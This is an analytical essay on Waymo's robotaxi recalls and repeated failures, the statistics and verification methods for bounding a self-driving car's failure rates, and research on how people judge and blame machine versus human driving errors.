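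On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The problem had therefore returned about a month before the Burlingame entries and continued for several days after them.

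Waymo listed similar numbers of entries in spring and autumn, with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The June repair may still have made each encounter safer while the number of encounters grew. The filings don't give the number of freeway miles, and by October Waymo had also started freeway rides in Austin. The two counts may also cover different kinds of event, because a closed lane isn't always a construction zone. But the repair didn't make the cars reliable enough for regular driverless service near freeway closures, and Waymo accepted this by taking them off the freeways again.

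The November recall also covers a broader problem than the June one, since it includes closed lanes in general. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, according to Waymo, a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in "unusual circumstances". That description could fit the old fault, a new one or several at once. Waymo was still developing the remedy when it filed the recall.

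### An officer the car could no longer see

Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision on 8 May. One of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward. It hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The car obeyed the signal only until the officer was out of sight. A careful driver would assume that the instruction still applied. In the school bus failures, the cars also stopped correctly and then left when they should have waited, although the causes Waymo gives are different. A test that ended when the car stopped would have passed it in both cases. To catch such mistakes, developers have to run the scene until it is safe to go, and briefly hide the officer or the stop arm during the wait.

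Waymo began installing this repair in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. AutoSpies attributes the later filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to people directing traffic. It is too early to tell whether the repair has held.

### Flooded roads

The flood recall shows the limits of a driving restriction as a temporary repair. The NHTSA report covers 3,791 cars, and the restriction was meant to keep them off faster roads that might flood.

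About a month after the restriction, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist attributes the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. The flooded areas may have been slower streets that the restriction didn't cover, or the forecasts and maps behind it may have missed some of the water. Either way, the cars still weren't reliably avoiding floods on their own, so Waymo had to stop service in whole cities rather than only restrict certain roads.

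### Comparing Tesla

According to BGR, NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's self-driving technology after 58 incident reports. That number is not directly comparable with Waymo's 23 violations in Austin. A Tesla owner who brakes in time may never report the mistake, while a Waymo car has no driver to prevent it, and cameras on Austin's school buses record it.

Supervision also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has held. If reports fall after an update, the software may have improved, or owners may have learned where it makes mistakes and started taking over earlier. To separate the two, an investigator would need data on takeovers, reported incidents, and how often the cars met the same situation.

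## What can be guaranteed about a learned driver

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the repair. By the company's own figures, they also injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Both can be true, because a company that calls its cars safe could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The car crashes less than human drivers on average | crash counts, mileage and a fair human benchmark |
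| The car passes a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters | tens of thousands of checked encounters with few or no violations |
| The car never hits the vehicle in front, if certain conditions hold | a mathematical proof, and evidence that the conditions hold on the road |
| The car never has a lapse of judgement | a complete definition of good judgement, and a check of every possible situation |

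Waymo has strong evidence for the claim about average performance. A large fleet could also collect enough encounters to put an upper bound on the rate of one kind of failure, and proofs exist for a few narrow behaviours. Nobody can show that a learned driver never has a lapse, because a driver with a small failure rate could still pass any number of tests.

### How many miles without a death

How far must a fleet drive without a death before its developer can claim that it is no deadlier than human drivers? Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, started from the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. Setting this to 5%, for a confidence C of 95%, gives

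n = ln(1 − C) / ln R = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of test runs. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to complete the required failure-free miles.

The 275 million miles must include no deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that several estimates in the billions, including RAND's, rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from a different formula, and it has little effect on the 8.8 billion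 figure, because the normal distribution works reasonably well with 96 deaths.

Injuries are easier to measure. Americans report about 77 per 100 million miles driven, so roughly 4 million miles without a reported injury would support the equivalent claim about injuries.

### A limit for school bus encounters

Testing a limit of one violation in 10,000 school bus encounters takes 3 ÷ (1/10,000), or about 30,000, encounters without a violation. Waymo's fleet would need about ten weeks at the earlier rough estimate of 3,000 encounters a week. One violation during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters.

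Somebody has to check every encounter, because an unnoticed violation would be counted as a clean encounter. Like test scenes, the encounters have to resemble the situations the claim covers. Even if the claim is true, a fleet with 3,000 encounters a week could still pass about 11 buses illegally in a 36-week school year.

Simulation can supply encounters faster and can also estimate overall crash rates. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The planner crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate, although it received perfect information about the objects around it. Measuring a rate close to the human one would require far more simulated driving because crashes would be much rarer, and any limit on the crash rate obtained this way would depend on how realistic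 the simulated traffic was.

### When the software changes

A developer who updates the software every month would never complete ten weeks on one release. The question is then how much the old encounters should count. If the old release had n clean encounters, the new one has m, and each old encounter counts as a fraction w of a new one, the limit is roughly

p ≤ 3 / (m + wn)

With 30,000 old encounters and 5,000 new ones, the limit depends mostly on w:

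| Weight given to old encounters | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the update changed nothing relevant) | 1 in 11,700 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 0 (start again) | 1 in 1,700 |

The clean encounters don't determine w. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers a related problem that insurers face when a fleet moves into new conditions. For a corrected map label, w might be close to 1. After retraining, a developer has much less reason to choose a high value, because the school bus behaviour depends on model weights that have changed. By Waymo's account, its school bus fault appeared only with the August 2025 release, so clean encounters from before August would have been misleading evidence about September.

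Log replay partly solves the problem. If the new release would have taken the same actions as the old one throughout a recorded encounter, the recording is still good evidence. The developer can then focus on the encounters where the two releases differ.

Waymo pools its releases when it publishes crash rates because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. For some outcomes, though, a single release could still provide useful evidence. At the human rate Waymo uses, 30 million miles would produce about six crashes with serious injuries, and a release that crashed at that rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of driving that far without one. At the national rate, the same distance would produce only about a third of a death on average, so a record without deaths would be very little evidence of safety.

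### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its comparison with human drivers covers all crashes, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
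| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

(The intervals are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, and treat the human benchmark as exact.)

The result for serious injuries is based on about three crashes; human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction in injury crashes has been stable for years. Kusano and other Waymo staff (2023) found an 80% reduction over the first 7.14 million miles.

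Waymo supplies the mileage and takes the crash data from reports it must file with NHTSA. Its researchers built the human benchmark from police records and traffic counts, excluding freeways. They weighted it towards the areas where Waymo drives most, and raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Journals have peer-reviewed the method.

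The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% (interval 60% to 75%) lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

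It is still unclear whether driverless cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the company doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers on comparable roads would be expected to have about 1.1 over that distance, and would have a one in three chance of having none.

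### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area, give 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from which streets each benchmark covers. If Teoh and colleagues' benchmark for all four cities, 1.49, replaced Waymo's, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 55% instead of 82%. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because its count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police.

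Many of the cars were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven ones. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless share was 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell about as much as those with injuries. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how large the reduction in injuries would be if every car were occupied.

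Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which matters for any study that relies on them. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answer matched in only 7 of them. Teoh and colleagues used human readers instead of a model, but the readers had the same kind of text.

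Waymo's 64 crashes are enough to show a large difference from human drivers, whose crash rate is already known precisely. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that Waymo's sample is tiny beside the 222 billion miles people drove in the same places, but the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of Waymo crashes, not on how the two mileages compare. The objection does hold for deaths, where Waymo's sample is too small to support a comparison.

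Insurance claims offer some evidence that doesn't rely on police reports. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. It had 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

All these comparisons include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers in the human average. Teoh and colleagues consider that average a legitimate benchmark but say that beating it doesn't by itself make a system safe. Waymo also compares its software in simulation with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road, but it can't turn this into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Other robotaxi companies don't publish enough mileage data for even the simple comparison. According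 to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, doesn't think the federal data are good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### A good average with a repeated failure

A crash rate omits errors that don't cause a crash. If Waymo's cars illegally passed two school buses each week, they would do so 72 times in a school year. If one pass in 1,000 injured a child, the expected number of injuries would be about 0.07 a year. Waymo's record contains about 183 injury crashes, so this failure would not noticeably change the crash rate, but parents would still have good reason to want it fixed.

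Averages also combine situations where a system does well with ones where it does less well. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, in which Waymo's car is often the one in front. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, found that automated vehicles had a lower chance of crashing in most comparable situations. But crashes were 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely during turns, according to Jang's summary of their results. Their data include cars with driver assistance, so the numbers may not apply to today's robotaxis.

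For the same reason, Waymo can't use the crash record to show that the school bus repair worked, however good its average becomes. It needs to count violations per encounter with a school bus.

### The curse of rarity

Dangerous events are so rare that they are hard to learn from as well as to count. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this is a basic obstacle to making learned drivers safe. A fleet can record millions of miles that contain almost no information about dangerous events.

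In an earlier version, Liu and Feng (2022) calculate how the rarity of crashes affects training. Each training step averages the gradients from many examples. Suppose that one example in a million shows a crash or a near miss, and that the gradients from ordinary driving average to zero, adding only random variation. If gradients vary equally in both groups, the variance of the average is a million times as large as it would be if training ignored the ordinary examples, and this noise hides the useful signal.

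The obvious remedy is to train only on dangerous events, which requires someone to decide which events those are. The policy must be trained on near misses that the car handled well as well as on crashes. Even a crash recording may show ordinary driving in the seconds before anything went wrong.

Liu and Feng's argument about rare events doesn't depend on their opening premise that no highly automated cars were commercially available, which is no longer true. The problem gets worse as a system improves because, as Kalra and Paddock point out, having fewer failures to count makes its performance harder to measure.

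### Proofs about a network

Formal verification avoids counting failures. It tries to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined set. A toy network shows how this works. Let x be the brightness of a stop arm, from 0 to 1, and let the car wait whenever the score is above zero:

score = max(0, 2x − 1) − 0.5 × max(0, 1 − x)

For any brightness from 0.7 to 1, the first term is at least 0.4, and the second term subtracts at most 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. The score is at least 0.25, so the car waits at every brightness in that range, including untested values. At a brightness of 0.5, the score is −0.25, and the car drives on.

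A driving network may have billions of weights and take in millions of pixel values. Bounds on its output usually become looser with each layer, until they no longer rule out the wrong answer, and exact calculations take too long.

Defining the inputs is even harder. A developer can describe every image that differs from one photograph of a stopped school bus by at most 1% in each pixel, and perhaps prove that the car will wait when given any of them. But no formula describes every image of a stopped school bus, so the proof may not cover the next bus the car encounters.

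Proofs about the planner, such as the one behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, depend on assumptions about perception and other drivers. Liu and Feng note that such assumptions can differ between scenarios, which makes them hard to write and verify.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require a developer to understand the network. It uses the network's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. For example, a developer who wants to know where a child beside a bus will be in two seconds could proceed like this:

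1. Collect 999 past predictions that were not used in training, and measure how far each was from the true position.
2. Sort the errors and take the 950th smallest, say 1.2 metres.
3. Draw a circle with that radius around the next prediction, and keep the car out of it.

The circle will contain the child at least 95% of the time if the new case comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones. This holds however poor the network is, because a poor network gets a larger circle. A new city, a school holiday, or a software update that changes how the car approaches people can change that mix and break the guarantee.

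The 95% target is also an average over all cases. If children beside buses make up 1% of cases, the circle could miss every one of those children and still meet the target. A developer could calibrate on school bus scenes alone, but a target of 99.99% would require at least 9,999 such scenes, so their rarity again limits what can be guaranteed.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor watches the system while it drives and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or stopping, when it detects danger. It makes the car safer only if it detects the danger in time and the fallback is safe.

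*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods for predicting danger tend either to be too cautious or to overlook real events. This happens because dangerous moments are rare. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe ones will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable and might cause crashes behind it. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real danger.

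Bai and colleagues propose training the predictor in stages, with a larger share of critical events in the data at each stage. This may well produce a better monitor, but a developer still has to test it. The monitor would have to catch every one of about 300 dangerous moments for the developer to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them.

### Why good judgement resists a definition

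Proving that a car never has a lapse would first require an exact definition of a lapse, which is difficult to write. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives an example in which an out-of-control truck approaches from behind and the car can escape by running a red light. Whether it should depends on who else is near the junction. A specification that forbids running red lights would count a sensible escape as an error, and one that allows it in emergencies has to define an emergency.

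Even the school bus rule needs exceptions, and each exception raises further questions, such as how certain the car must be that a person waving it past is a police officer. People settle such cases by asking what a careful driver would have done, which also requires judgement.

The 2018 paper therefore replaces the demand for correctness with a probability. It gives every simulated situation x a safety score f(x), such as the smallest gap to another road user, and estimates

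p = P(f(X) ≤ γ)

where γ is the lowest acceptable score and X is a situation drawn from a model of ordinary traffic. This is something a developer can measure, but the result is a limited failure rate and not a guarantee of good judgement. It also depends on the traffic model and on the choice of score.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

Supporters of modular systems argue that a developer can set a requirement for each component and check it separately. If four components each fail in at most one of 40,000 school bus encounters, then at most one encounter in 10,000 involves any component failure, regardless of how the failures overlap. The developer can also prove things about a hand-written planner that nobody can prove about a large network.

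Checking components separately has drawbacks. Showing that each component fails at most once in 40,000 encounters takes 120,000 clean encounters, four times as many as testing the whole car against one in 10,000, although all four components could use the same recordings. The developer must also show that the car always waits when every component meets its requirement. Separate checks can easily miss faults like Waymo's school bus fault, which arose from the way a new prediction method and older features worked together. In most modular systems, perception is still a trained network, so any proof about the planner depends on a network whose behavior is unproven.

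Defenders of end-to-end systems can reply that what matters is how the whole car behaves. Kalra and Paddock's formula and the limit of one in 10,000 apply in the same way to either design. Autoware's planner also shows that a separate, readable planner can drive badly even with perfect perception.

On this evidence, modular systems have an advantage for proving narrow properties, such as that the planner never chooses a path past a detected stop arm. A hybrid with a rule outside the network allows the same proof. Neither design needs less road evidence to establish average crash rates or limits on particular failures.

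Human drivers have no such guarantee either. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. At the average American rate, that driver has a 99% chance of never being involved in a death, and a driver ten times as dangerous still has a 94% chance, so a clean lifetime record barely distinguishes the two. A driver who meets two stopped school buses each school week has about 3,600 encounters in 50 years, far too few to show a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. A robotaxi fleet could collect the necessary 30,000 encounters in ten weeks because its cars share the same software, but this also means that one fault can appear in all of them.

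## How people judge a machine's driving error against a human's

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that driverless taxis were "not perfection" but were safer than human drivers. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies were transparent about safety. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, said of self-driving vehicles, "I think they need to be held to a higher standard."

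Many people seem to agree with Sumwalt, but how strict they are depends on what a researcher asks them. The experiments measure four different things:

| Measure | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Required safety | How much safer than a human driver must the car be? |
| Blame | The car has hit someone. How much is it, or its maker, to blame? |
| Trust after an error | Now that it has made a mistake, do you still rely on it? |
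| Willingness to ride | Would you get in? |

Someone could blame Waymo heavily for passing a school bus and still take one of its taxis home that evening.

### How safe people say the cars must be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China without asking any of them for a safety target. Half considered human-driven cars and half self-driving ones. They rated a series of risks, such as one person in 10,000 dying on the roads each year, as never, hardly, easily or fully acceptable. The researchers then fitted a line for each kind of car:

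A = a − b log₁₀ f

A is the share of people who find a risk easily or fully acceptable, f is the yearly risk, and a and b come from the answers. Rearranging the formula gives the risk that a chosen share of people would accept:

f = 10^((a − A)/b)

Dividing the result for human-driven cars by the result for self-driving cars gives the extra safety that people implicitly demand. For deaths, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe.

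In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Peng Liu warned that a single survey was "not conclusive". He later repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Liu, Wang and Vincent report in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that the average ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

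The ratios are fairly consistent, but the risks behind them are strange:

| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 85 | 188 |
| Acceptable to half of respondents, human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable to half of respondents, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human-driven cars only if they killed about one-ninetieth as many people as they do now. To satisfy half of them, self-driving cars would have to be about 376 times as safe as today's human-driven cars, rather than four or five times as safe. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day. The survey is therefore less useful for deciding how safe self-driving cars should be before a regulator approves them than for showing that people demand more of machines than of humans.

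In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 people, in a sample chosen to represent the United States, how much safer than average a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Some answered for a self-driving car and others for a human driver with a known record. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the crashes average drivers have.

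A later experiment with 1,925 paid online workers used rankings instead. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The 11-point gap is evidence of a double standard. But the standard for the human is also demanding, since people take taxis every day without knowing anything about the driver's record.

A car that is safer than 79% of drivers doesn't necessarily have 79% fewer crashes than average. Some respondents to a second national survey, of 896 people, may have confused the two measures, because the question explained safety in terms of the chance of dying in a crash and then asked for a ranking.

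### Blame for the same mistake

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave people short stories in which a crash was caused by the same mistake, made by either a human driver or an automated car. In both studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed the automated car more overall than the human driver.

Blame in the second study also depended on the situation. It averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unusual ones (such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get round a stationary vehicle) and 47 in complex ones. Passing a school bus in plain view would probably count as simple, so people would blame either kind of driver heavily. But the study found no clear difference between human and machine drivers in simple situations, so the evidence for a double standard is weaker for that kind of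 lapse than for mistakes in harder situations.

Franklin and colleagues admit that the extra blame for machines may look small on a 100-point scale. They expect news coverage and conversation to magnify it, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. They did test whether people blame cars more because they think cars drive better and so hold them to a higher standard. Participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving, which contradicts that explanation.

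Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever one broke a rule, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine.

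Legal training doesn't seem to remove the double standard where it exists. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports data from 933 trial judges in two studies, one on fault and one on damages. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one on identical facts, and rated injuries as more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused them. A judge might have a reason to hold a company more responsible than a private driver, but the same injury is equally serious whether a person or software was driving. The injury ratings are therefore one of the clearest signs of bias in these studies. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) expect jurors to be harsh as well, and predict larger and more frequent punitive damages.

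### When a person shares the driving

The pattern can reverse when a person is also in control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) described cars with two drivers, one in charge and one ready to step in. In the critical cases, the first driver kept going towards a pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. When one driver was human and the other a machine, people blamed the human more, whichever was in charge:

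| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 (a choice between hitting one person and five) | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 (told as a newspaper article) | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 (study 4 repeated with a national sample) | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last row deserves the most weight because its sample resembles the American public. The effect is still present, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.3 points, but it is about a quarter as large as in study 4. Franklin and colleagues also recruited online workers, so the extra blame for machines that they found might also shrink in a more representative sample.

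When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives average ratings of 53 for a human who intervened wrongly and 50 for a machine that did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In an experiment, a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian got 76 points of blame, while a car supervised by a person got 60. If this holds outside the experiment, Tesla would get less blame than Waymo for the same lapse because a Tesla owner is at the wheel. Awad and Levine worry that the public will react too weakly to faults in supervised cars. After a Tesla driver died in 2016 while using Autopilot, rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

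Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people hold the driver responsible even for crashes the driver could not reasonably have avoided. But a study summarised in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* found that people blame a semi-automated car's automation and manufacturer more than its driver. Small changes to the scenario people are asked to judge, such as how much warning the driver gets, could plausibly shift the blame either way.

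### Crashes the car did not cause

People may also hold a company liable for a crash in which its automated car did nothing wrong. According to *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023), people who read about such a crash notice that the person inside wasn't in control. They imagine that a human driver would have avoided it, and conclude that the technology interfered. As a result, they hold the maker of the automated car more liable than either the maker or the driver of an ordinary one.

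The participants would sometimes be right to look beyond fault. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than other drivers expect, so they keep running into the back of it. None of the crashes would count as the robotaxi's fault, but its passengers could be twice as likely to get hurt. Counting all crashes, not just at-fault ones, would include this harm. The participants' reasoning is weaker because they assumed that a human would have done better. That argument needs evidence that a careful driver could have avoided the crash.

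### Trust, fear and getting in

The best-known research on trust after an error comes from outside driving. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied tasks such as predicting students' performance. According to Awad and colleagues' summary of the finding, people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same error.

For cars, the evidence is less direct. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and Shariff and colleagues think widely reported deaths contributed to the rise. But two polls can't isolate the effect of one crash, and both predate most of today's robotaxi services.

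Trust and fear can also have different effects. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi with the average safety of human drivers. Some imagined a human at the wheel and others a self-driving car. Students found the risk of the self-driving taxi less acceptable, and lower trust accounted for the difference better than fear or dread did. In a further study, both lower trust and stronger negative feelings accounted for people's reluctance to ride. Someone might therefore accept robotaxis on the street and still be too frightened to use one. (The students rated trust and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so the study can't prove that one causes the other.)

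Trust doesn't have a simple relationship with blame either. Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted automated cars more also blamed them slightly more, although trust explained less than 3% of the variation. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, people who distrusted the technology were the most inclined to hold a maker liable for a crash it didn't cause. These findings may be compatible, since people who trust the cars may feel let down by a real mistake, while those who don't may suspect a mistake where there was none. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, link both blame and trust to people's beliefs about how capable the cars are.

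### What people say and what they do

Waymo's taxi service is busy despite the survey answers, probably partly because its passengers are unusual and partly because the answers don't predict behaviour. A small minority of enthusiasts can keep a fleet of a few thousand cars busy. In the second American survey, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked among the worst drivers, but only one would ride with a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who, soon after getting in, went from nervous to comfortable and then to trusting the car too much.

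Public anger at robotaxis can grow even as demand for them rises. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed a popular shop cat in San Francisco, and the uproar led a city supervisor to call for letting local voters decide how robotaxis operate, Baron reports. Ridership figures would not have shown this anger. Surveys of willingness to ride might not have either, because residents can object to the cars whether or not they use them.

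Hypothetical questions are also weak because they state the car's safety as a fact, while a real passenger has only a company's claim. Someone who says a self-driving car must avoid 80% of crashes may want that much safety, or may want a margin in case the number is wrong. Wanting a margin would be sensible, since even specialists disagree about which human benchmark to use for Waymo. An experiment could separate these reasons by telling some participants that independent researchers had confirmed the figure.

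Most of the experiments also describe a single crash, so they don't test how people judge a mistake that recurs after the company said it had fixed it, as happened with Waymo and school buses.

### Better drivers and stranger mistakes

Most people think they drive better than average. In the first American survey, the median respondent thought that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. In the second, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People who rated their own driving highly also demanded more of self-driving cars.

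People's belief that they drive more safely than average explains some reluctance to ride, and it is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose, as an invented example, that out of 100 drivers, 90 have 0.5 crashes each in a decade and the other ten have 5.5 each. The average is one crash. A car that is 10% safer than average would have 0.9, nearly twice the rate of most drivers, so those 90 people would be right to keep driving themselves. A few bad drivers can raise a real average this way too. However, only half of drivers can be safer than the median, so many people who put themselves in the top quarter must be wrong.

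People's belief that they drive better than average is also unlikely to be the main reason they demand safer machines. When Shariff and colleagues told online workers about this bias, their average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then accepted less safe human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't fall by a detectable amount. At best, the belief justifies comparing the cars with a careful driver, and only for people choosing whether to ride. When a city decides whether to allow robotaxis, the relevant comparison is with the people who would otherwise be driving.

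Another common complaint is that the machines make errors no human would. A strange error can be more dangerous than a familiar one because other people can't anticipate it. Motorcyclists choose their following distance assuming the car ahead will brake only for a reason, and some have run into the back of Zoox test cars that braked needlessly. But if such errors injure people, the crash rate already includes those injuries, and judging the machine more harshly because the cause was odd would unfairly count them twice.

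If a car fails in a way its developers never imagined, they have good reason to search more widely, because their tests probably lack that whole type of situation and related failures may exist. But the strangeness of machine errors can't fully explain why the public judges them more strictly, because Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed machines more in complex situations where humans make mistakes too.

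### One mistake in many cars, and again after a repair

When failures are correlated, many cars can fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of mishandling a road closure on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten cars will fail each day, and hardly ever more than 20. If they all depend on the same fault, no cars fail on 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The average is ten a day either way, but emergency services could cope with ten stranded cars much more easily than with a thousand.

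Correlated failure therefore justifies measures that limit how many cars can fail together, such as staged releases and a fast way to stop the fleet. It also makes one car's mistake more worth investigating, though not more blameworthy. Five people also drove past the school bus in Austin in January 2026, but correcting one of them would change only that person's driving, whereas a fix to Waymo's software would apply to thousands of cars.

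Repetition after a promised fix is a stronger reason. Suppose an outsider starts out 80% confident that a company's repair process is sound, meaning that only 10% of its repairs fail. If the process is poor, 60% fail. After one failed repair, the chance that the process is sound is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08/0.20 = 40%

and after a second it is only 10%. (The starting figures are invented.) It would be reasonable to demand much more evidence for the next repair, just as an insurer charges more after a driver's second crash. The calculation does assume that the repair itself failed, which the remote assistant's wrong answer in January doesn't show.

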